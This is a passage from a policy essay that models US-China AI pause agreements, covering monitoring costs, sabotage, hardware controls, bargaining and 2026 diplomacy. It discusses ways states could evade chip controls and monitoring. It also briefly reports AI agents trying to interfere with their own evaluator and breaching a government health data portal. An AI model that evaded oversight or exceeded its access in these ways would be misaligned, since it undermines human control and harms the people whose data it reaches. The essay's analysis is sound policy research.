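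2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*)).

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides and dividing by 2.2 shows that e^(−*mw*) can be at most 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms then gives

*mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring at level *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Even with that much monitoring, the response window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

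At the start of the pause, the window is the 12 months that the follower would need to catch up with the frozen leader. Compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner:

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
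| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Cooperation holds until month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. After that, the leader is due to restart before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies and the model does not predict that cooperation fails. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. At the original monitoring cost, a delay of just one month in restarting moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

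At the start, monitoring needs only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time to make cheating unattractive. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and a rival worried about an irrational or desperate leader might want better odds. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

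These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's estimates. The more general result is that the window shrinks if compute grows while the best permitted AI stays the same.

Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the frozen leader, even temporarily. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, in month 39.6. If all that mattered were reaching that level first, temporarily overtaking the leader would not be decisive, and the agreement would be safer than the dates suggest.

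### What Plan A would do to the clock

The follower in Gan's model is weak. It makes 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and its research is equivalent to what the leader could do with about 1.7 percent of its own compute. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement cannot begin at the original monitoring cost.

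Under Plan A, China would gain on the United States in both compute and algorithms, leaving less time to answer a breakout. Gan finds that if the countries are equal and a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement works at the original cost. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, cooperation holds until month 12.4.

How long cooperation lasts also depends on what the countries expect from a race. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of control instead of 50 percent, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to gamble on a breakout, so cooperation ends in month 10.8.

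Plan A's five-year pause holds AI at the level of the best human experts. Gan's example freezes AI much earlier, at systems that can automate machine learning engineering, and assumes that expert-level AI makes research ten times as productive for the same compute. A breakout from Plan A's pause would therefore be much faster. But the window would shrink more slowly, because Plan A projects that compute will grow by a factor of about 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034, compared with 4 in Gan's example.

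Negotiators could also make cooperation worth more. If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, the risk of catastrophe under the agreement falls. In Gan's example, this raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and makes cooperation last until month 25.5. Stopping the growth of compute would keep the window from shrinking in the model, but secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten it.

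### If the response is sabotage

Gan's formula can also show what happens if the injured country sabotages a cheat instead of restarting the race, although Gan does not make this calculation. Suppose sabotage cuts the payoff of a caught cheat from 1.0 to 0. That is about what Gan's values imply for a country that spends 0.8 on AI, gains no control and still faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Complying is then at least as good as cheating if

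2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−*mw*), or *mw* ≥ ln(3.2/2.5) ≈ 0.247.

Without an agreement, the countries would still race, so the most they would pay for monitoring is unchanged. The required window falls from 6.89 months to about 4.4 months (0.247/0.0556). By Gan's catch-up times, cooperation would last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. If the sabotage took a month to carry out, cooperation would last until about month 25.

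This assumes that the injured country would carry out the sabotage. To be worth doing, sabotage has to leave that country better off than restarting the race, which is worth 1.0 to it. It may not if the cheat retaliates or both countries lose their data centres. If the cheat expects a 50 percent chance of sabotage and a 50 percent chance of a race, the required window is 5.4 months, which is still an improvement. But if the injured country's alternative to sabotage is to do nothing, a caught cheat can expect 1.6, and the window has to be 10.4 months. Relying on sabotage could therefore be worse than relying on a race if it leads a government to neglect its ability to restart the race.

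The calculation also assumes that monitors never accuse an innocent country, as Gan does. Suppose that an innocent country has some chance of suffering the same response as a caught cheat, and leave out what a false accusation costs the accuser:

| Chance of punishing an innocent country | Window needed if the response is a race | Window needed if the response is sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 4.4 months |
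| 10% | 9.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 20% | 13.6 months | 12.7 months |

False alarms make complying less attractive, since a country might suffer the punishment anyway. A 10 percent chance of a false alarm is enough to cancel sabotage's advantage over Gan's error-free race. At 20 percent, neither response works even on the first day, when the window is 12 months. Sabotage still deters slightly better than a race, but it does more harm to an innocent country, which loses 2.5 instead of 1.5.

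The leader might also have longer to sabotage the follower than to restart. It has to restart before the follower catches up, but it can sabotage the follower for as long as it can reach the follower's data centres. It may not have this extra time if the follower has used its better AI to protect those data centres.

### Compute as dry tinder

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A delays an intelligence explosion but would make a later one much faster, because it holds back software while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth in compute would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke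 down in 2040.

Banned algorithms would add to the danger, because everyone would know them and a country that broke the deal could use them all at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to try. Each would have reason to fear that another would start first. This is the commitment problem again, with a shift in power that might take only days.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion were 99 percent likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one could add little to the risk. But Davidson also considers a world where a shortage of compute prevents an intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction is only 10 percent. Plan A could supply the missing compute there and make the outcome far more dangerous.

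A somewhat more dangerous race would help Gan's agreement, because a country caught cheating would face a worse outcome. If the risk of catastrophe in a race rises from 40 to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the required window falls from 6.9 to 4.9 months. But above about 53 percent, the injured country would rather let the cheat go ahead than join the race, so its threat to restart is no longer believable.

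Gan finds the same problem when the game uses the simulation's own risk estimates, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The countries would need 6.1 months of safety research before either could credibly threaten to restart, so something else would have to hold the agreement together until then. After that, cooperation would last only until month 10.4.

Sabotage could do that, since the injured country would not have to run a dangerous race itself. Davidson raised the dry tinder when commenting on a draft of Plan A, and he says it is why mutually assured compute destruction is so central to the plan.

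Davidson doubts that the two countries could act fast enough. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its new models and algorithms to safety before losing its data centres. It could also have secretly disabled the switches in its chips and sent troops to protect the buildings. He suggests keeping each country's armed forces away from its own data centres and training all AI systems to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment.

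The destruction would eliminate China's new compute, but China would keep the better algorithms and probably the better chip technology it had gained during the deal. Davidson worries that these gains, together with China's industrial strength, could let it win a later race. American leaders who shared that worry might see the plan as a permanent loss even if enforcement worked perfectly.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Less compute would pile up, so a breakdown of the agreement would be less sudden. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and the world would lose the safety advantage he sees in relying on compute. He suggests favouring algorithms that work well only on very large systems, or only on the chips that legal projects use, so that a small secret project would gain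 little from stealing them.

He is not sure which approach is safer, but he would start with software because it is easier to add compute later than to persuade people to destroy it. This is a good argument while nobody knows whether destroying compute quickly would work. It also fits Gan's model, in which slower growth in compute preserves the response window. But Gan calculates that window by assuming that both countries' permitted AI stays frozen, so it may not apply to a plan in which software keeps improving.

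### Why the race may return at the end

An agreement that holds through the early years could still fail when superintelligence is close. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two countries deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of winning, D the harm from a catastrophe and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

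Winner: *a*V − (1 − *a*)D − I

Loser: −(1 − *a*)D

A catastrophe harms the loser of the race as much as the winner, so its cost, D, doesn't affect which of them a country would rather be. A country prefers to go first whenever *a*V, the chance that the AI is safe times the prize, is greater than I, the cost of deployment. Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 100. Each country will rush to deploy for any prize above 2, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 102. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Raising the cost of a catastrophe widens this range, because the upper limit rises while the lower one stays at 2.

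Verification helps early on, because a leading country that knows its rival is years away can take the time to make its AI safe. Near the end, the same information could cause a panic, because a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe AI of its own to avoid being dominated. Tan expects verification to replace a continuous race with a calm period and then a sprint.

The calculation assumes that someone will deploy. If both countries held back, neither would suffer D, and a larger catastrophe would be a stronger reason to hold back. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and cooperation can be stable if the harm from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of going first. The suicide region therefore describes what happens once governments stop believing in an agreement, but it does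 not show that they will stop.

Tan's main remedy for the sprint is to share the prize, so that losing is less frightening. In the example above, the countries would wait as long as is best for both together only if the loser got about 49.5 percent of the value, almost an equal split. Even a smaller share would reduce the pressure to rush, but the loser has to believe that the winner will hand it over. A winner with a decisive advantage could keep everything, so a promise to share does not solve the commitment problem unless something binds the winner beforehand.

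### Which kind of agreement gives a cheat the smallest gain

Hardware might provide some of that binding force. In their study of hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement, one in which chips verify what countries do and one in which chips enforce the rules. In the second kind, the chips might block the training of any model above a certain size. No country could change the chips' rules alone, so the winner could not easily abandon an agreement built into its own computers.

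They ask when a country should stay in an agreement instead of starting a race. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth W and losing is worth nothing, staying is better when

W(1 − *r*)*v* < 1,

where *r* is the risk of catastrophe in a race and *v* is the chance that the first country to cheat wins. With W at 1.5 and *r* at 10 percent, cheating pays only if the first cheat has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, a 56 percent chance is enough.

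In the model, losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, which could make the gamble more tempting. They also note that a country far ahead has a better chance of winning and so less reason to join. Its rival could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive.

Aarne and Petrie expect a country to gain less by cheating on an agreement based on verification than on one enforced by the chips themselves. Under verification, the other country can abandon the limits as soon as monitors expose the cheating, so the cheat does not get far ahead. If the chips enforce the rules, a country that secretly finds a way around them may run its AI freely while its rival is still trying to unlock its own chips.

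But the ability to respond immediately also makes a breakdown dangerous. Under verification alone, both countries have large amounts of compute that they can turn to forbidden work overnight. Aarne and Petrie recognise that this could start an extremely fast race, much like the one Davidson fears. The added danger might discourage cheating, but any cheating that did happen would do more harm.

They think enforced rules could be more stable if a country could gain a decisive advantage before anyone had time to respond, perhaps within hours. In 2025 they did not find such a rapid gain particularly plausible. On Davidson's figures, it becomes plausible by the end of Plan A, when an intelligence explosion could take less than a day. The two countries might therefore do best to start with verification and add stronger controls to the chips as compute grows, provided they trust the controls by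 then.

Plan A's encrypted "continue" messages are a control of this kind. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state which had secretly freed its own chips from such controls could shut down everyone else's by refusing to approve their updates. Under Plan A, it could do the same by withholding its messages. Its own AI would keep running while its rival's data centres shut down, and the rival would have to fall back on physical force.

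## Whether the United States and China could settle the terms

Even if both countries fear disaster and would benefit from a deal, they can still fail to agree on its terms. Friedman lists some of the questions negotiators would face: who keeps the technological lead, who gets access to frontier research, who sets the limits on capability, who inspects sites linked to the military, and how to divide the gains after a slowdown.

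### Who keeps the lead

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that terms attractive to Beijing would be unacceptable to Washington, and vice versa. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. These are the concessions American politicians would find hardest to make. But if a deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

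A made-up example shows when he would be right. Suppose the two countries can divide a deal worth 100 however they like. If they race instead, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and otherwise the winner gets all 100. Suppose both also think that, without a catastrophe, the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 56 to the United States and 24 to China, so any deal that gives China between 24 and 44 is better for both.

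But if the United States thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and China thinks it has a 50 percent chance, the United States will want at least 64 and China at least 40. That adds up to more than 100, so no deal is possible. If both thought the risk of catastrophe was 30 percent, they would settle for 56 and 35, which leaves room for a deal. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest when both governments are confident of winning and neither is very afraid of the race itself.

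As of 2026, talks were difficult because the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by the broadcaster VOA. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. With those strengths, China may not believe it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid being left behind.

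A member of the AI Futures Project replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the country falling behind is usually more eager for one. This is a fair point, but it means the two countries may want a deal at different times. They might both want one when they are nearly level, though in Gan's model that is when cooperation is hardest to sustain.

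The AI Futures Project also expects Chinese leaders to take superintelligence more seriously as its importance becomes obvious. Friedman thinks they could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to stronger AI from an international consortium. Joining would expose sensitive research, constrain the military and loosen the Communist Party's control.

Even a rule that treats both countries alike would affect them differently. Suppose they agree to stop at a certain level of capability, and the United States is eight months ahead. If each country stops when its own AI reaches that level, the United States loses its lead while it waits for China to catch up. If both stop as soon as either reaches it, China stays behind for as long as the pause lasts. A compromise might let China close the gap by two months a year as long as it complied, and so catch up in four years.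 But China would have to trust the United States not to end the arrangement before then.

Negotiators could also try to agree on a fixed balance of compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests linking the quality of the chips America exports to the performance of China's own, so that the United States keeps a constant advantage instead of the largest possible one. A lead in compute would be easier to measure than a lead in capability. But this arrangement would still leave China behind, so it looks more like an opening American offer than a settlement.

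Friedman doubts that either government could do what Plan A requires. American data centres and AI laboratories are private property, Congress controls spending, courts would hear the owners' claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies much more easily, but in Friedman's view it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work.

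### Who decides what is too dangerous

Two governments that agree on today's limits may disagree about the next discovery. In Plan A's story, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because tests before release reveal little about the safety of a model that can gain new abilities afterwards. The dispute reaches the American president and Xi Jinping, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi accepts a ban that also applies to the United States. Countries in the story generally ban a training method if a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

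*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would settle the matter this way even without an agreement, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements are supposed to narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are meant to do. Plan A describes in detail how each government could see and destroy the other's compute, but not how they would decide what anyone may use it for.

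The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal. They think open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. The critic answered that the lack of structure could keep governments from signing, because leaders who signed would definitely be giving a rival the power to cripple their country's economy, while the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain.

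The rival might also use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might calculate that it depends less on AI chips than the United States does and would therefore gain an advantage if both countries lost theirs. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would start the destruction on a whim.

The AI Futures Project is probably right that muddling through would be better than a race, but leaders deciding whether to sign would want to know more than that. The choice of voting rule alone could make a large difference. Suppose each government independently recognises 70 percent of dangerous methods, but also objects to 20 percent of safe ones:

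| Rule | Share of dangerous methods banned | Share of safe methods banned |
|---|---|---|
| Either government can impose a ban | 91% | 36% |
| Both governments must agree to a ban | 49% | 4% |
| Two votes out of three, with an equally competent third member | 78% | 10% |

If either government can impose a ban alone, most dangerous methods will be banned, but each government can block the other's harmless research to win concessions. If both must agree, the government whose company discovered a method can veto a ban on it. A third member would prevent deadlock but would have the deciding vote whenever the two powers disagree, and the critic doubts that the United States or China would give any other country that much influence.

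Ruling on a suspected breach is even harder, because the accused state would be one of the two judging the case. It could block the ruling if it had a vote, as it could on the Executive Council in the MIRI draft treaty. Without that vote, the accuser would decide alone, much as it would under MAIM. Commercial arbitration often handles this problem by having each party choose one arbitrator and those two choose a third. A standing panel of that kind could rule on a narrow question, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, and leave the response to the governments. It would have to work quickly, since Plan A allows only two months for the last step to superintelligence.

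Formal procedures can also fail if a powerful member dislikes the results. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. Still, if an AI agreement had a clear procedure, each government could easily see when the other was refusing to follow it, and would learn something about the other's intentions.

### A pact about when to brake

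In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes narrowing what the two countries would have to agree on. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's authority against money laundering, doubts that they will soon agree on privacy, censorship, military use or the values AI should serve. She thinks they could agree on catastrophic risks, because neither benefits from losing control of an AI that can copy itself, build its own successors or help someone make a biological weapon.

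She would therefore have the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when those signs appear, rather than negotiate how fast AI should advance. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual increases in compute use. The slowdown or pause would begin before AI reached the dangerous capability, since it might be too late afterwards.

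She thinks perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that complying is the rational choice. Deterrence has to meet the same condition, so her pact doesn't require trust but still needs monitoring and some kind of penalty.

Governments can promise a conditional slowdown more easily than they can accept an immediate one, and those that think the danger is exaggerated can sign because they expect the conditions never to be met. But several of her warning signs had arguably appeared by the time she wrote. AI was doing more AI research, and in July OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Thresholds low enough to count these events would require a slowdown at once. If the thresholds were higher, the governments would have to agree on how much higher, and the leading country would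 still expect to reach them first.

### Throttling as something to trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also see the lead as a problem, because they expect China to reject any pacing deal that would keep it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to bring about a mutual deal. Under that deal, which their subtitle calls "Trade Throttling for Pacing", the United States would give up its ability to throttle China in return for both countries slowing down.

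The most obvious thing for the United States to restrict is China's supply of advanced chips. The United States already does this, so a threat to tighten the restrictions is easier to believe than a threat to bomb data centres. It can also tighten them gradually and relax them later without attacking anyone.

In the earlier bargaining example, no deal was possible when the United States expected to win 80 percent of the time and China 50 percent. Throttling might make a deal possible by persuading China that its chance was only 30 percent. China would then settle for 24 and the United States would still want 64, leaving 12 to make a deal worthwhile for both. But the restrictions might also make the United States more confident. If it came to expect a 95 percent chance of winning, it would want 76, and nothing would be left.

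Throttling could also make a deal possible just by causing both countries losses. If each country would lose 5 from a trade conflict during the race, the original demands of 64 and 40 would fall to 59 and 35. China has its own ways to inflict such losses. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) notes that Xi has threatened to withhold minerals that the United States needs for advanced computers and weapons. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

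Washington has softened its chip controls once for fear of disrupting trade, according to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025). American companies would also object to a long conflict. Lawfare reports that Chinese orders made up more than 20 percent of 2022 sales at companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm.

The threat may also weaken over time. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States has some years to trade the restrictions for concessions, but each new restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips.

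Throttling works too slowly to replace sabotage as a response to cheating. Chips that China has already installed would keep running after a new export ban, so the ban would do little against a breakout that took a few months. Throttling is more useful for getting China to sign a deal than for enforcing one.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at each of their three meetings between May and November 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Both governments also used the term "strategic stability" to describe their relationship. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the term. This ambiguity is useful at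 a summit, but it would be dangerous in an agreement that each side enforced by destroying the other's data centres.

In September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes both governments' accounts of the Washington summit that followed. In the American account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that surpasses people. In the Chinese account, AI "must be kept under human control", and the two countries could continue their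 dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse.

Neither account mentioned slowing down. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Xi was more measured in public and spoke of developing AI for good under human control. China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan cites, calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A few days after the summit, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

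On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again.

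After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. He added that this has "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories need to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

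The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because it "may be too super", though he had been reluctant to add any in September. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the same month, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The two leaders were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

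### From building confidence to slowing down

Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to escalate. The dialogue and the incident channel fit this description. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they have no verification or enforcement. The Shenzhen understanding is closer to a limit, but nobody has said how either government would check that the other was complying.

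A slowdown would need a good deal more:

| | What existed by early December 2026 | What a slowdown would need |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | None on training or compute | A ceiling that both governments can measure |
| Information | Talks and a planned channel for incidents | Regular declarations of chips and training runs |
| Checks | None | Inspections or monitoring devices |
| Disputes | Contact between officials and leaders | A way to rule on a suspected breach in time |
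| Response | None agreed | Consequences that both governments expect |

Even the incident channel needed more work. After the September summit, Berkowitz reported that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using it. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed by VOA, says both countries would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about an incident, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. These would be modest steps, but a later slowdown could build on all of them.

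Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw lessons from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both governments see some value in taking part. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that technical experts share research without bargaining over concessions. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had minimal trust. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, suggests beginning with misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors.

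These are sensible places to start because neither country has to give up its own progress. For the same reason, success there may be weak evidence that they could agree to slow down. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warns that important groups may not engage with pacing until one or both governments call it a priority or at least a possibility. If the governments wait for trust before raising the subject, AI may advance faster than the talks.

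Friedman would also build up gradually, but toward arms control. He suggests starting with notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres and common tests for a few catastrophic capabilities. The United States could relax some export controls in return, and restore them if China stopped cooperating. From the start, he would also want outside dispute resolution, notice periods for withdrawal, and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Plan A would be a distant possible endpoint. This route is more believable than a single grand bargain in 2029, but it would take longer, and Plan A predicts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes.

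The Cold War precedent may not reassure Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American describes telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Other countries with chips and sites

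The United States and China could not carry out a slowdown alone. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and the Netherlands and Japan supply machines that the chip factories need. Friedman expects these countries, the European Union and the hosts of data centres to bargain for access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the industry. He thinks Plan A assumes without justification that these conflicts won't arise when it says getting worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy".

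Countries other than the United States and China would have some leverage at the start, since tracking new chips depends on the cooperation of the factories that make them. They would have more later, because under Plan A they would own almost half of the world's compute by 2040, and a limit that did not bind them would not cover any of that compute. But if they got votes in proportion to their compute, China might fear that American allies would outvote it.

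Data centres abroad are already part of the rivalry. The American restrictions of 16 November cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Just Security describes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as stuck in the middle of the competition, and notes that Washington could use its control over chips to win diplomatic concessions from other countries. Such countries would have more at stake in a slowdown, because companies facing limits at home would pay more for compute in places without them.

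Plan A would put new American data centres in Mongolia, a term that Trump has made harder to imagine. After Shenzhen he said the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres abroad, and KJZZ reported that he announced penalties for those that tried. A later president could reverse the policy, but would have to explain why the country's most valuable computers should be in a place chosen because China could easily destroy them.

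Other countries share the risks. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia would not necessarily have received a warning through a channel between the United States and China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says some of the most useful safeguards, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide, though it thinks the United States and China must lay the foundation.

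The two governments might also settle their differences at the expense of people who have no part in the talks. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that Plan A's monitoring would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. The plan's guarantee that companies keep no record of users' requests covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, while up to 100 billion could run without that protection. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance could be worse if a few companies or one government won the race. Another commenter asked why Washington and Beijing would choose a version that protected privacy when they could agree on one that did not, since each government has a stronger reason to check the other's chips than to make sure the other respects its citizens' privacy.
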